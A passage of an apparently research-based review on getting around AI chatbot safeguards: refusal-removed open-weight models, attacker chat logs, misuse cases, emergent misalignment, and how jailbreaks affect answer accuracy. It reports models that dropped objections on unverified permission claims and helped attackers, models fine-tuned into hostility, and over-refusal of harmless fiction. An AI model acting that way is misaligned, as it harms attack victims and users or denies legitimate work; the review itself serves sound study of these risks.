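| A data set for removing safeguards | 178 |
| Something unrelated (a false match) | 5,367 |

The census counts pages, so the same model can appear many times. At least 1,055 publishers had produced originals, and 61% of them had published only one. Production sped up in November 2025, from an average of about 89 originals a month to about 338, after the release of a program that automates much of the work.

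Most of the repackaging is compression. An original model may be too large for a home computer, so other people compress it, convert it to a convenient format and publish the result under their own accounts. They rarely seem to coordinate with the original publisher. Some copies also end up on a second site that has different owners.

Deleting one page does not make a model unavailable. The copies don't depend on the original or on each other, so if the site removes the original or one copy, the rest keep working. Anyone who has already downloaded the model can also upload it again. After 10a Labs had gathered its data, the site removed an account that had published 936 copies. 10a Labs reports that copies of those models persist elsewhere but does not say how many.

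There are about 2.4 copies for every original, but they are spread unevenly. One publisher's 192 originals account for around 1,800 copies, an average of more than nine each, while everyone else's originals average fewer than two. Some originals may have no copies, and deleting those could make them hard to find. Three accounts made about half of all the copies. Acting against a few accounts would therefore have more effect than acting against the many people who produce originals, but it would not recover what others had already downloaded.

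### What people build with them

10a Labs also searched a code-sharing site for applications that used, recommended or defaulted to a model with its refusals removed. Of the 1,643 it found, 37% were general-purpose chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and 16% were programs for processing documents. The rest included coding tools and 92 applications for sexual role-play or storytelling.

The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, months before the jump in new models. 10a Labs attributes the faster growth to an easier way of installing existing models, which suggests that the difficulty of installing models had held developers back more than a shortage of them.

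GPT-5 classified 411 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for hacking, fraud, writing malware, or content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. The last criterion is broad and could include some legal erotica. The other 1,232 (75%) were "ambiguous", meaning they could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes.

The two categories cover every application, so none counted as harmless. A program that summarises confidential files on a lawyer's own computer would be classed as ambiguous at best. 10a Labs points out that developers deliberately chose models without safeguards, but they could have had many motives, including irritation at over-refusal. The 75% therefore does not measure suspected wrongdoing.

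The 25% is uncertain too. GPT-5 classified each application once, no person checked its decisions, and 10a Labs did not measure how often it was wrong. Suppose that only 300 of the 1,643 applications were malicious, and that GPT-5 classified 90% of the malicious applications and 90% of the others correctly. It would flag 270 malicious applications and 134 others, or 404 in total. That is almost the number 10a Labs reports, but a third of the flagged applications would not be malicious. GPT-5 could also have missed malicious applications whose descriptions sounded respectable.

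Even a perfect classification would describe only what developers publish. The applications had about 11,600 stars (a kind of public bookmark) in total, or about seven each, so many are probably small personal projects with few users. But the census left out private code, direct downloads and Chinese sharing sites, and a serious criminal has little reason to publish a tool under a public account.

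### Which methods suit which users

No study has recorded both the motives and the methods of a representative group of users. Grosse and Ebert asked people only why they had tried to get around a refusal, and chat logs show only the methods people tried. Still, what each method requires and what it produces give some idea of who would want to use it.

A curious user has little at stake and can test a chatbot's limits in a few minutes by asking outright, pasting in a famous prompt or inventing a silly character. Such a user has little reason to install a model whose refusals have been removed, because it would have no limits to test.

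A novelist asking for a scene will naturally explain the book, so an honest request has the same form as a fictional jailbreak. Safeguards that react to that form will block novelists along with people who use a story as cover, as Claude v1.3 did when it refused harmless role-play. A writer who is often refused has a practical reason to switch to a model whose refusals have been removed. The 92 role-play and storytelling applications suggest that some people have done so for sexual fiction, though these projects averaged fewer than four stars each.

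Partisans seldom need to get around safeguards, because stating a political identity or assigning a persona is usually enough to change a chatbot's position. The exception is persuasion aimed at a particular group, which OpenAI forbids. A campaign can lie about its purpose, but anyone producing thousands of messages also needs a method that keeps working. An open-weight model is better for this than a jailbreak, because no company can change the model after it has been downloaded.

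A criminal may not need a jailbreak. A fraudster who wants a polite letter in the style of a bank can often ask for an ordinary business letter without saying what it is for. For requests that a chatbot would recognise as criminal, copied jailbreak prompts are unreliable, and each attempt leaves a record with a company that can close the account. Criminals can avoid both problems by using a private computer to run a model altered so that it no longer refuses.

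Open-weight models are catching up with closed ones on cybersecurity tasks. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on these tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This weakens the argument Yu and colleagues made in 2024 that criminals would still want to jailbreak commercial chatbots because open-weight models performed worse and the larger ones needed expensive hardware. The larger models do still need that hardware. The most common refusal-removed models in 10a Labs' census have 3 to 8 billion parameters, which makes them small enough for a laptop but far smaller than GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. A criminal who wants the strongest open-weight models must buy much more computing power or rent it from a company that may keep records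 of its own.

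## How much harm is intended, and how much safety is lost?

Some people get around safeguards to commit crimes. In the records they leave behind, an unverified claim of permission is often enough to get past the safeguards. Nobody knows what share of users these people make up. Models with their refusals removed answer about four-fifths of unsafe requests, compared with about a fifth for ordinary open-weight models. These figures measure how many refusals disappear, but the harm that follows also depends on whether the answers are correct, what the user could have found elsewhere and whether anyone acts on them.

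### What attackers typed

Criminals have good reason to avoid questionnaires, but researchers can sometimes study their files instead. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026, analyses prompts, instruction files and programs that the network company's security researchers recovered from attackers' machines. Some of the material came from coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex, which let a model write and run software. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers had accidentally exposed the material online.

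The researchers found only simple disguises. Most of the time the attacker told the model that the work was allowed, for instance by claiming to own the target, and the model complied without asking for proof. Some attackers split a job into parts that looked innocent on their own. Others saved the claim of permission where the model would read it at the start of every session, so they never had to repeat it.

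Security staff often make the same claims truthfully, so a stricter rule would add to the over-refusals they already complain of.

The hackers in these logs mostly used closed models, according to Axios, even though running an altered model on a private computer would have left no record with an AI company. They may have wanted better performance or not worried about being caught. The pattern could also come from how the researchers found their cases, since careful criminals are less likely to leave files exposed. Cisco Talos does not count the attackers or the refused requests, so its "most of the time" cannot be converted into a success rate.

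### What the attackers achieved

Cisco Talos concludes that safeguards gave little protection. Its own cases are more mixed:

| What the attacker was working on | How the model responded | What the files show afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A tool for knocking websites offline with floods of traffic | Built a basic version, then objected repeatedly | Apparent control of nearly 2,000 Android TVs, but no record of an attack |
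| A system for sending bulk email to old addresses | Called the plan close to phishing, then accepted an unverified claim that the recipients were former users | Real messages went out, and Gmail began to limit them |
| A system for stealing passwords and access keys from servers | Unknown, because no conversation survives | Material from 54 targets, from a list of 9,180 |
| A network of other people's computers mining cryptocurrency | Helped to run the attacker's servers, with no recorded link to the mining tools | Up to 582 connected miners, and payments to the attacker |
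| Attacks on small apps inside the messaging service Telegram | Resisted, so the attacker switched to a refusal-removed model | Stolen data on more than 1,300 users of one app |

In the Telegram case, the first model's refusal delayed the attacker but didn't stop the attack or protect the app's users, because a substitute was available. The attacker spent a long time arguing with the first model, then found that the altered one did the work quickly.

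In the first case, the model objected only after it had delivered a working tool. Its objections still hampered the attacker, who understood little programming and had to keep persuading the model to fix problems.

The email case shows that a model may drop an objection on very little evidence. The model had objected that the mailing lists appeared to come from unrelated businesses. When the user claimed that the people on them had once belonged to his own site, it withdrew the objection and made up an innocent explanation for the lists' names.

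The mining network made money from other people's computers, but the surviving conversations don't show that the attacker used the model for the mining. The attacker did use AI widely on the same servers, so a count of "crimes involving AI" would include this case, even though the same mining might have happened without a chatbot.

Skill made a large difference throughout. Novices could write malicious programs that technically worked but struggled to improve them. One expert group split its attacks among more than a dozen AI agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks by itself. Each agent received only a small part of the plan. The group broke into a series of targets, mainly in Southeast Asia, and the researchers found almost no sign that the models resisted.

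Some people in the logs were apparently doing legitimate work. Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report security flaws. One user had a list of permitted targets from a real bounty programme and produced more than 40 carefully documented findings. Others mentioned bounties but showed no sign of having permission, and the models often asked them for proof. A Brazilian user seemed to be a junior security consultant with a client, yet had the model try about 1.9 million passwords on a website, without success. Cisco Talos acknowledges that it often could not tell a real assignment from an invented one, even with access to the whole conversation.

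### Fraud, hacking and influence in other reports

AI companies publish reports on misuse they detect. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* describes one such case from February 2025, in which OpenAI banned accounts it linked to China. The users had asked ChatGPT to debug a program meant to monitor social media for human rights protests and report them to the Chinese authorities. They also had it write sales pitches and translate protest announcements. A user who didn't mention the purpose might not need a jailbreak for any of these tasks.

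The same paper cites a reported attack in which someone used Claude Code to break into Mexican government systems and take data on more than 100 million people. The tool reportedly planned and carried out most of the campaign. Cases like these show that serious misuse happens, but not how common it is, because they cover only incidents that somebody detected and decided to publicise.

Some users also use political propaganda techniques for commercial fraud or marketing. To promote a mobile game, the bulk-mail operator had a model draft emails that exploited a party rivalry in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and claimed, without support, that one side had overtaken the other. It is unclear from the logs whether anyone sent the emails.

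Even less is known about models that people run at home, since the developers can't see what users ask. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports anecdotes, including some from people who said they had used altered models to make pornography. It also reports that the Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit that monitors extremists, found someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bombing. The claim may have been an empty boast.

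According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove a model's safeguards, and the concern is a smaller number of highly motivated people. But someone else may already have removed the safeguards. In 10a Labs' census of models with their refusals removed, 110 of the applications were connected to Telegram, where people without technical skills can chat with such a model.

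### How much more an altered model answers

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) measured how refusals change when people alter open-weight models. He collected 8,608 pages offering altered models, too many to test, so he tested 20 from the main families, along with five unaltered models for comparison. He gave each model 50 unsafe requests on subjects such as fraud, election disinformation and evading regulations. GPT-5 judged whether the model had complied fully or in part. Its judgments matched Sokhansanj's own on 299 of 300 sampled replies.

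The altered models complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for the unaltered ones. The September 2025 preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild* had reported 74.1% and 18.8%. In both sets of figures, the altered models complied about four times as often.

The comparison group has only five models, so one unusual model can noticeably shift its average. An unaltered DeepSeek model answered 39% of the requests, which means the other four averaged about 14%. The two groups also aren't the same models before and after alteration, so the gap of about 61 points is only a rough measure of what the alterations did. The change was clearest for directly harmful instructions, such as help with phishing, where compliance rose from almost nothing to more than 75%, too large a difference for the choice of models to explain.

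A model can lose refusals without making the public less safe. Sokhansanj based some requests on Chinese and European regulations, including China's rules on social stability. By this measure, a model like R1 1776 would count as less safe for answering questions that the Chinese government wants chatbots to avoid, even though it was altered to answer them.

The altered models still refused about a fifth of the requests, and their behavior changed least on requests for biased or stereotyped material. Size had little effect on how often they complied. Some models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion, so a user doesn't need an especially large model to avoid refusals. The test did not measure the quality of the answers.

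Sokhansanj also counted 43.1 million downloads of the altered models. By comparison, a single popular unaltered model from Alibaba's Qwen family had 38.4 million. The number of people is smaller than either figure, because someone who installs the same model on several machines can be counted several times.

Developers have few reliable ways to prevent such alterations. In a November update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) described the technical protections for open-weight models as immature.

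Leading commercial chatbots now resist most attempts to get the most dangerous kinds of help, but their protection varies between companies and subjects.

Users may not need to get around safeguards on less guarded subjects. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* reports tests of ChatGPT's public website between March and May 2026. ChatGPT gave substantial help with 33 of 55 plainly worded requests about surveillance and 40 of 55 that used a jailbreak. The two sets covered different tasks, so the difference doesn't show how much the jailbreaks helped. Some tasks, such as setting up facial recognition across several cameras, could also have a lawful purpose. Even so, jailbreaks have less to add when a chatbot already answers 60% of plain requests.

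The researchers read every reply and found that ChatGPT sometimes declined a request but then supplied detailed instructions or working code. A test that checked only for an apology at the start would count such a reply as safe.

### When bad training spreads

Training a model on bad examples can change its behaviour well beyond the subject of those examples, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers were hostile or malicious, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

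The intention implied by the examples mattered. When the researchers changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, the hostile answers disappeared, even though the code was the same. One explanation is that an assistant who secretly gives people dangerous code seems to wish them harm, whereas one who helps with a class exercise does not. The model may learn to imitate the malicious character in the first case.

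Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* by training models with as few as half a billion parameters on bad medical, financial and sporting advice. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that resembled a "toxic persona" and helped control the behaviour. Training the model on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore it.

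Most changes users make can't have this effect, because jailbreaks, custom instructions and personas don't change the model's weights. A jailbroken model may behave badly for the rest of a conversation, but it doesn't learn anything lasting from the jailbreak.

Removing refusals does change the weights, so the risk is more realistic there. Betley and colleagues tested this with a model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. It accepted many more of them than the insecure-code model did, but was much less likely to give malicious answers to ordinary questions. A model that helps a user commit fraud will therefore not necessarily cheat that user.

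That result covers only one of the several methods publishers use to make refusal-removed models. Suppressing the internal activity behind refusals involves no bad examples, so it seems less likely to teach a model hostility. Fine-tuning a model on abusive text or false advice is riskier, even if the aim is only to write a convincing villain. Sokhansanj's results cannot answer this question because every request in his test was meant to be unsafe. Testing it properly would mean asking the same altered models ordinary questions and looking for harmful answers nobody wanted.

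### Raine v. OpenAI

Some safeguards protect the chatbot's user. In April 2025 Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they claimed wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence.

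The family acknowledges that ChatGPT repeatedly urged Adam to seek help. They allege that he got past some of its safeguards by falsely giving a harmless reason for his questions, and that ChatGPT had told him it could answer if he had such a reason. They also say OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. On the day they sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve.

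In its November 2025 response to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and argued that he had misused ChatGPT. Its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's consent, and prohibited bypassing protective measures or using the service for self-harm. The company also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way it had been programmed to act.

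OpenAI's argument has some force when an adult user lies in order to harm someone else, since the company can't check the story. It is weaker for a safeguard against suicide. A company can expect some people in a crisis to resist attempts to stop them, and a rule against getting around safeguards gives them little protection. A harmless explanation also deserves less trust when the user has already described wanting to die, as the family says Adam had.

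The case is still some way from a resolution. At the end of January 2026, a judge in San Francisco coordinated 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health, including this one, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By July there were about two dozen. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that lawyers expected at least 50 and that the litigation could last for years.

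In early August, the court was still organising the plaintiffs' legal team (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Others are suing separately. In one week in October, eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs filed complaints against OpenAI, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

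The accounts of Adam's conversations are still claims in a lawsuit that has not gone to trial. If the family is right, a circumvented safeguard was one of several failures, which also included replies that ChatGPT gave without any workaround. The court may have to decide how much each failure contributed to his death, and it can't determine that from a compliance rate.

### From an answer to a harm

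A model can comply without anyone being harmed. The hobbyists who got drug recipes from chatbots did it as a game, and in a test such as Sokhansanj's, the person asking is a researcher who won't act on the answers.

An invented example shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose people send 1,000 unsafe requests to an ordinary open-weight model and 1,000 to an altered one. At Sokhansanj's rates, the altered model gives about 610 more answers. If a tenth of those go to people who intend to act on them, and half of that tenth are good enough to use, about 30 remain. If two-thirds of those users could easily have found the same help elsewhere, the altered model has made a difference to about ten people.

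Nobody has measured these shares, and a different guess at any of them would change the total in proportion. People who seek out an altered model may also be more likely to mean harm than other users. Even a small number of harmful users could do great harm, because one person who got real help with a biological weapon could do far more damage than ten clumsy phishing emails.

It is easiest to judge whether the user could have found the same thing elsewhere when the answer is a fact. If a recipe is in a library book, a chatbot that repeats it has added little beyond convenience. Public availability is a weaker argument when the model also does the work. The attacker who stole passwords and access keys relied on security research and sample code that were already public, but the model combined them into a system that could search a huge list of targets. Without it, someone with modest programming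 skills might have taken far longer to build the system, or never finished.

Refusals have some effect, since most of the refused conversations in the chat logs ended at the refusal. But a company's success in blocking requests overstates how much crime it prevents, partly because people can use other models, as the Telegram case shows.

Poor answers can also limit the harm. The bulk-mail system never passed one of the standard checks that email providers use to verify a sender, and the model spent many of the sessions fixing faults it had introduced. Some features of the password thief's software did not work as described. A compliance rate counts any program the model agreed to write, whether or not it works.

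Circumvention can also make systems safer if the person who finds a weakness reports it. A company that learns of a new jailbreak can train its next model to resist it or adjust a filter. The user with more than 40 documented findings was reporting weaknesses in ordinary software, and a model that refused to discuss attacks would have hindered that work. But reports take time to check, and Cisco Talos also found inexperienced users having models write and submit bounty reports that the users probably couldn't explain. Such reports give reviewers more work and few useful discoveries.

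The harm a weakness causes depends largely on who hears about it first. A tester who tells the company privately gives it a chance to act before others copy the method. Posting the method publicly may get a faster response, but anyone can use it until the company acts.

Weaknesses in open-weight models are harder to fix because the developer can't change copies that people have already downloaded. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers may also be able to study an open-weight model to find flaws in similar closed ones.

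## Do chatbots still give reliable answers once their safeguards are bypassed?

Chatbots often still give reliable answers after a bypass, but this depends on how the user got past the safeguards and what they then ask. Some jailbreaks make a model fail at math problems it can normally solve, while others barely affect its accuracy. Removing refusals from an open-weight model usually leaves its scores on standard tests within a few points of the original. But those tests can miss other changes, and a user reading a fluent answer is unlikely to notice that it is worse.

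### Willingness and accuracy

A compliance rate measures how often a model answers. Accuracy measures how often its answers are right. Suppose a model answers 10% of a set of requests and gets 80% of those answers right. After someone bypasses its safeguards, it answers 90% of the requests but gets only half of the answers right:

| Per 100 requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 8 | 45 |
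| Wrong answers | 2 | 45 |
| Refusals | 90 | 10 |

The user now gets more than five times as many correct answers, and accuracy would have to fall below about 9% for the user to get fewer than the original eight. But each answer is as likely to be wrong as right. A programmer who can test the code is better off than before, while someone who has to take a medical answer on trust is probably worse off.

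The model may always have been bad at the questions it used to refuse, so the lower accuracy in this example doesn't prove that the bypass damaged it. To find out whether it did, researchers have to ask the same questions with and without the bypass, and know the right answers.

Some researchers who use chatbots to label large amounts of text, such as social media posts, add a jailbreak so that the chatbot won't refuse to read hate speech. In *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, an early study of how jailbreaks affect accuracy, Salinas and Morstatter (2024) gave an old version of ChatGPT 11,000 harmless questions from 11 tasks, including spotting sarcasm and solving word problems. It got 78.6% right without a jailbreak, and 67.1%, 60.4%, 6.3% and 4.1% with four popular ones.

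The two lowest scores were mainly due to ChatGPT refusing to answer. About 90% of its replies to those jailbreaks were invalid, mostly refusals, and Salinas and Morstatter suspect that OpenAI had trained it to reject those particular prompts. Very roughly half of the few valid replies were right. The other two jailbreaks produced few invalid replies, so most of their drop in score came from wrong answers. Adding a greeting or a "thank you" lowered the score by less than one point, which suggests that the content of the jailbreaks lowered the scores, not just the extra text.

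### Jailbreaks tested on sums and biology questions

Judging the quality of a jailbroken answer about a weapon takes an expert, and outsiders seldom have an unrestricted copy of the model for comparison. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by making models refuse questions that are easy to mark. They used system prompts or fine-tuning to make Llama 3.1 models refuse mathematics or biology questions. They could not retrain Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they reworded school maths problems to be about bombs or drug smuggling, which triggered the model's own safety training. Then they applied eight kinds of jailbreak and marked the answers.

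In the worst case measured, the model lost 92% of its normal accuracy, counting only the questions it answered. A loss that large would take a model that normally gets 94 sums in 100 right down to about eight.

The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the method. Methods in which a second AI model keeps rewriting the request until the first one answers were among the most damaging. Showing the model many examples of an assistant complying reduced accuracy only a little. Directly telling the models to ignore the instruction to refuse didn't reduce it at all, so the models had kept their ability while refusing, and the losses came from the jailbreaks.

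How often a method got an answer did not reliably predict how accurate the answer was. Some methods got Claude to answer more than 99% of the reworded sums, but its accuracy fell by as much as 26%. To check that strange wording wasn't the cause, Nikolić and colleagues measured this drop against Claude's accuracy on the same sums reworded to be about unicorns and magic potions.

The exact figures are less certain for jailbreaks that seldom worked. With most of the jailbreaks, one Llama model answered fewer than half of the sums, and the ones it answered may have been easier or harder than average.

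### Stronger models lose less

Nikolić and colleagues found no clear advantage for larger models, but newer research found one. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's Claude models, using multiple-choice questions about biology and other sciences. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red teamers. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it could reason at length before answering, and only 2% under the most effective attack on Anthropic's filters.

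The two studies may disagree because they tested different jailbreaks. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks in one study disguised the question in a code, a method that Nikolić and colleagues did not test. A strong model decodes the question and goes on to answer it, but a weak model often fails to decode it. Greater ability helps much less if the jailbreak has garbled the question itself.

Jailbreaks also reduced performance more on questions that required more reasoning. Averaged over all the models, the loss in performance was 21.8% on the test that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that depended most on recall. Longer jailbreaks tended to cause larger losses. In a preliminary trial, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals had to carry out a task by itself, and some of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average. The extra text may take up capacity that the model needs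 for reasoning, but Zhu and colleagues did not test that explanation.

Their figures probably understate what a casual user would lose. They put every question to the jailbroken model in ten different ways and kept the best score for each jailbreak. This suited their aim of learning how much a determined attacker could get out of a model, and they advise companies not to rely on jailbreaks making the answers worse. Someone who pastes in a copied prompt and asks once doesn't benefit from that selection. All five models are also behind Anthropic's current ones, which would probably lose less if the trend has continued.

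### Removing refusals from the weights

A model whose refusals have been removed needs no jailbreak, so users can ask questions plainly, without extra text that could interfere with the answer. But the change to the model's weights may have damaged its other abilities. Publishers of these models often advertise that it hasn't, and several tests largely support that claim.

*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports a test of six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers suppressed the internal activity behind refusals and gave each model 1,000 questions from a general-knowledge exam. Scores rose slightly in four models and fell in two, by at most 2.1 percentage points.

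*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) reports that the method used to remove refusals can matter more than the model. Young compared several removal programs and had full results for three models. Scores for general knowledge and common sense never fell by more than 1.6 points, but scores for school mathematics were less predictable. One model originally solved 70.9% of the mathematics problems, compared with 52.1% after one program had altered it and 72.4% after another. A person who downloads an altered version of that model may not know which program its publisher used, or that the choice could change the mathematics score by about 20 points.

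Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, then tested 42 altered versions of ten models, most of them considerably larger. The change in their average score across five tests of knowledge, reasoning, following instructions and programming ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9. All but one of the 42 also refused fewer harmless requests than their originals, a benefit for users frustrated by over-refusal.

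Failures were rare in the same study, but a variant method that Young ran only as a control lowered one Gemma 4 model's scores by 21.4 points on average and by 53 points on one programming test. Programs that remove refusals commonly check for damage by comparing the first word or so of the altered model's replies with the original's, but in Young's results this check did not predict how much ability a model had lost.

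Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they reply, seem to lose more ability than ordinary chat models when their refusals are removed. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, removed refusals from four reasoning models and found that they typically lost 5% to 30% of their scores on harmless reasoning tests. The removal also worked less reliably than in chat models. One possible reason is that refusal can arise at many points in a reasoning model's working, which would make it harder to separate from the rest of the reasoning.

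A model that keeps its abilities after its safeguards are bypassed may still be no use for the tasks it used to refuse. Young cites an experiment in which removing refusals raised a model's compliance with unsafe requests from 10% to 47% but barely improved its score on a security task, from 0.46 to 0.50.

### 21,600 calls on Polish shares

Most tests of side effects count right answers. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) instead tested whether a model's inclinations changed, using a task in which skill makes almost no difference. The models played the research director of an investment fund and predicted whether the share price of each of 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall over the coming weeks. They did this once a week for 18 weeks between March and July 2026. For each prediction, every model received the same analysts' notes and debate transcript.

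Fafuła tested two models, one from Google's Gemma family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family, each in its original form and in a version altered to remove refusals. Each of the four versions made every call five times, for 21,600 calls in all. Neither original ever refused on this task, so any difference between a model and its altered version was a side effect of removing refusals.

| Change after refusals were removed | Gemma | Qwen |
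|---|---|---|
| Share of calls that a price would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence (0 to 1) | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of the model's criticism of its own call | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of that criticism | 3.7 to 2.7 | 3.5 to 1.3 |

Both altered models were more optimistic than the originals. The overall rise in share prices during the period can't explain the gap, because the original and altered versions had the same evidence. The gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell, at 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen.

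With refusals removed, the two models' stated confidence moved in opposite directions. Gemma's average barely changed, but the share of its calls with a confidence of 0.6 or less rose from 16% to 30%. Qwen became clearly more confident. Fafuła argues that if removing refusals had simply made the models less inhibited, both should have become more confident. This is reasonable, but two models are too few to show what usually happens.

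The optimism did not make the models more skilled at investing. None of the four versions did better than buying the shares and holding them. The altered Gemma did better than the original in rising weeks and worse in falling ones, as would be expected of any investor who bet on a rise more often.

Fafuła preregistered three predictions before collecting the data and confirmed only the one about optimism. Another was that the original models would more often state a confidence of 0.45 or lower, which failed because almost no call from any version was that low. The third was that the originals would express more doubt. The last row of the table fits this prediction, but Fafuła finalized the list of doubt words only after the run and so treats the result as exploratory.

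The experiment was also limited to one task in one language, with the models playing one role, and Fafuła worked alone. Both altered models came from the same publisher, which has not fully disclosed its procedure. The shift could reflect optimism about prices, general positivity or a tendency to say yes, and a test about shares alone can't distinguish between them. Nobody has shown that an altered model gives more optimistic advice about an illness or a lawsuit.

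If a repackaged copy of a refusal-removed model behaves oddly, the cause could be the removal of refusals, the compression or a faulty file, and the user has no easy way to tell which. Fafuła's pilot suggested that removing refusals made a model less doubtful, but the two copies had been compressed in different ways. With uncompressed copies, the altered Gemma's stated confidence fell slightly. Fafuła later discarded a run after finding that one altered model had come with an outdated file that garbled its instructions.

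### How small and large losses can both be real

Many of the results conflict less than they seem to. A jailbreak adds something to the request that the model has to handle along with the question, and altering the weights doesn't. So it is not surprising that the largest typical losses come from jailbreaks, or that the loss varies with how much a jailbreak distorts the question.

Long tasks also magnify small errors. Suppose a model gets each step of a calculation right 99% of the time, and an alteration lowers this to 97%. On a one-step question, the loss is two points, which could easily go undetected in a test of ordinary size. On a ten-step task where every step must be right, the success rate falls from about 90% to 74%. This would help explain why mathematics and reasoning decline more than recall in several of these studies, although Nikolić and colleagues found no greater loss on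 harder mathematics.

Most of Young's altered models were close to their originals, but a few combinations of model and method went badly wrong, which an average can hide. A publisher can truthfully say that removing refusals usually does little harm to a model, but a user may still have downloaded one of the exceptions.

Exams with right answers can't detect the kind of change Fafuła measured. The altered Qwen followed its instructions exactly as well as the original but made more optimistic calls. The same exams could also miss several other changes to a model's character, including hostility learned from bad training examples and a political lean acquired through fine-tuning.

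### What a user can notice

Users can see a refusal and can usually see garbled text, but they can easily miss a wrong answer in clear prose. In one example from Nikolić and colleagues, a model correctly worked out that the answer to a problem about two workers' pay was 20 kilograms of cargo. After the researchers changed the cargo to drugs and jailbroke the model, it explained its working in detail but made a mistake in a middle step and answered seven, which a user would have had no reason to doubt without redoing the sum.

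Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, found that many replies that automated tests counted as successful jailbreaks were wrong or invented, and that some gave precise but false figures. A curious or reckless user who followed such a reply could be hurt.

Cautious wording is not a reliable sign of accuracy either. Fafuła's altered models used fewer hedging words, although their judgments were no more accurate. The altered Gemma stated lower confidence but stuck to its judgments just as consistently when asked again. A user could have noticed the extra optimism only by asking the original model the same questions many times and counting the answers.

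A model playing a persona that is told never to refuse may also make things up, because saying "I don't know" would break character by declining to answer. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, two small models each described 38.8% of the subjects correctly. The first declined to answer about 31% of the time and invented something in 30% of cases, while the second declined less than 3% of the time and invented something in 58.7%. When they did answer, the first was right 56% of the time and the second 40%. These are different models, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when someone overrides the caution of a single one.

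There is little direct evidence about such personas. One jailbreak that Salinas and Morstatter tested discouraged ChatGPT from using the language of refusal, and it made ChatGPT less accurate. But every question in that test had an answer, so the test could not show whether ChatGPT would invent an answer where none existed.

In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) studied three reasons a model might withhold an answer: the question is ambiguous, the model lacks the knowledge, or answering would be unsafe. They tested lack of knowledge by asking about things that don't exist, such as who wrote a made-up novel. The three kinds of withholding shared a component in the model's internal activity, and changing one kind also affected the others. Pushing a model away from safety refusals might therefore also lead it to make up answers, such as an author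 for the novel.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar overlap in six models. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise safety refusals from a model's internal activity, then tested it on refusals caused by lack of knowledge. It was right 80% to 86% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals and tested on safety refusals was right only about 60% of the time. The safety signal evidently contains much of what the two kinds of refusal have in common, so removing it could plausibly also make a model less likely to admit that it doesn't know an answer.

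*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a change of this kind, but in the opposite direction. Suppressing the activity behind "I don't know" in three models led them to answer between 72% and 100% of a set of harmful requests. This confirms that admitting ignorance and refusing harmful requests are linked, but it doesn't establish that suppressing safety refusals makes models invent more. None of these three studies tested a persona written into a prompt.

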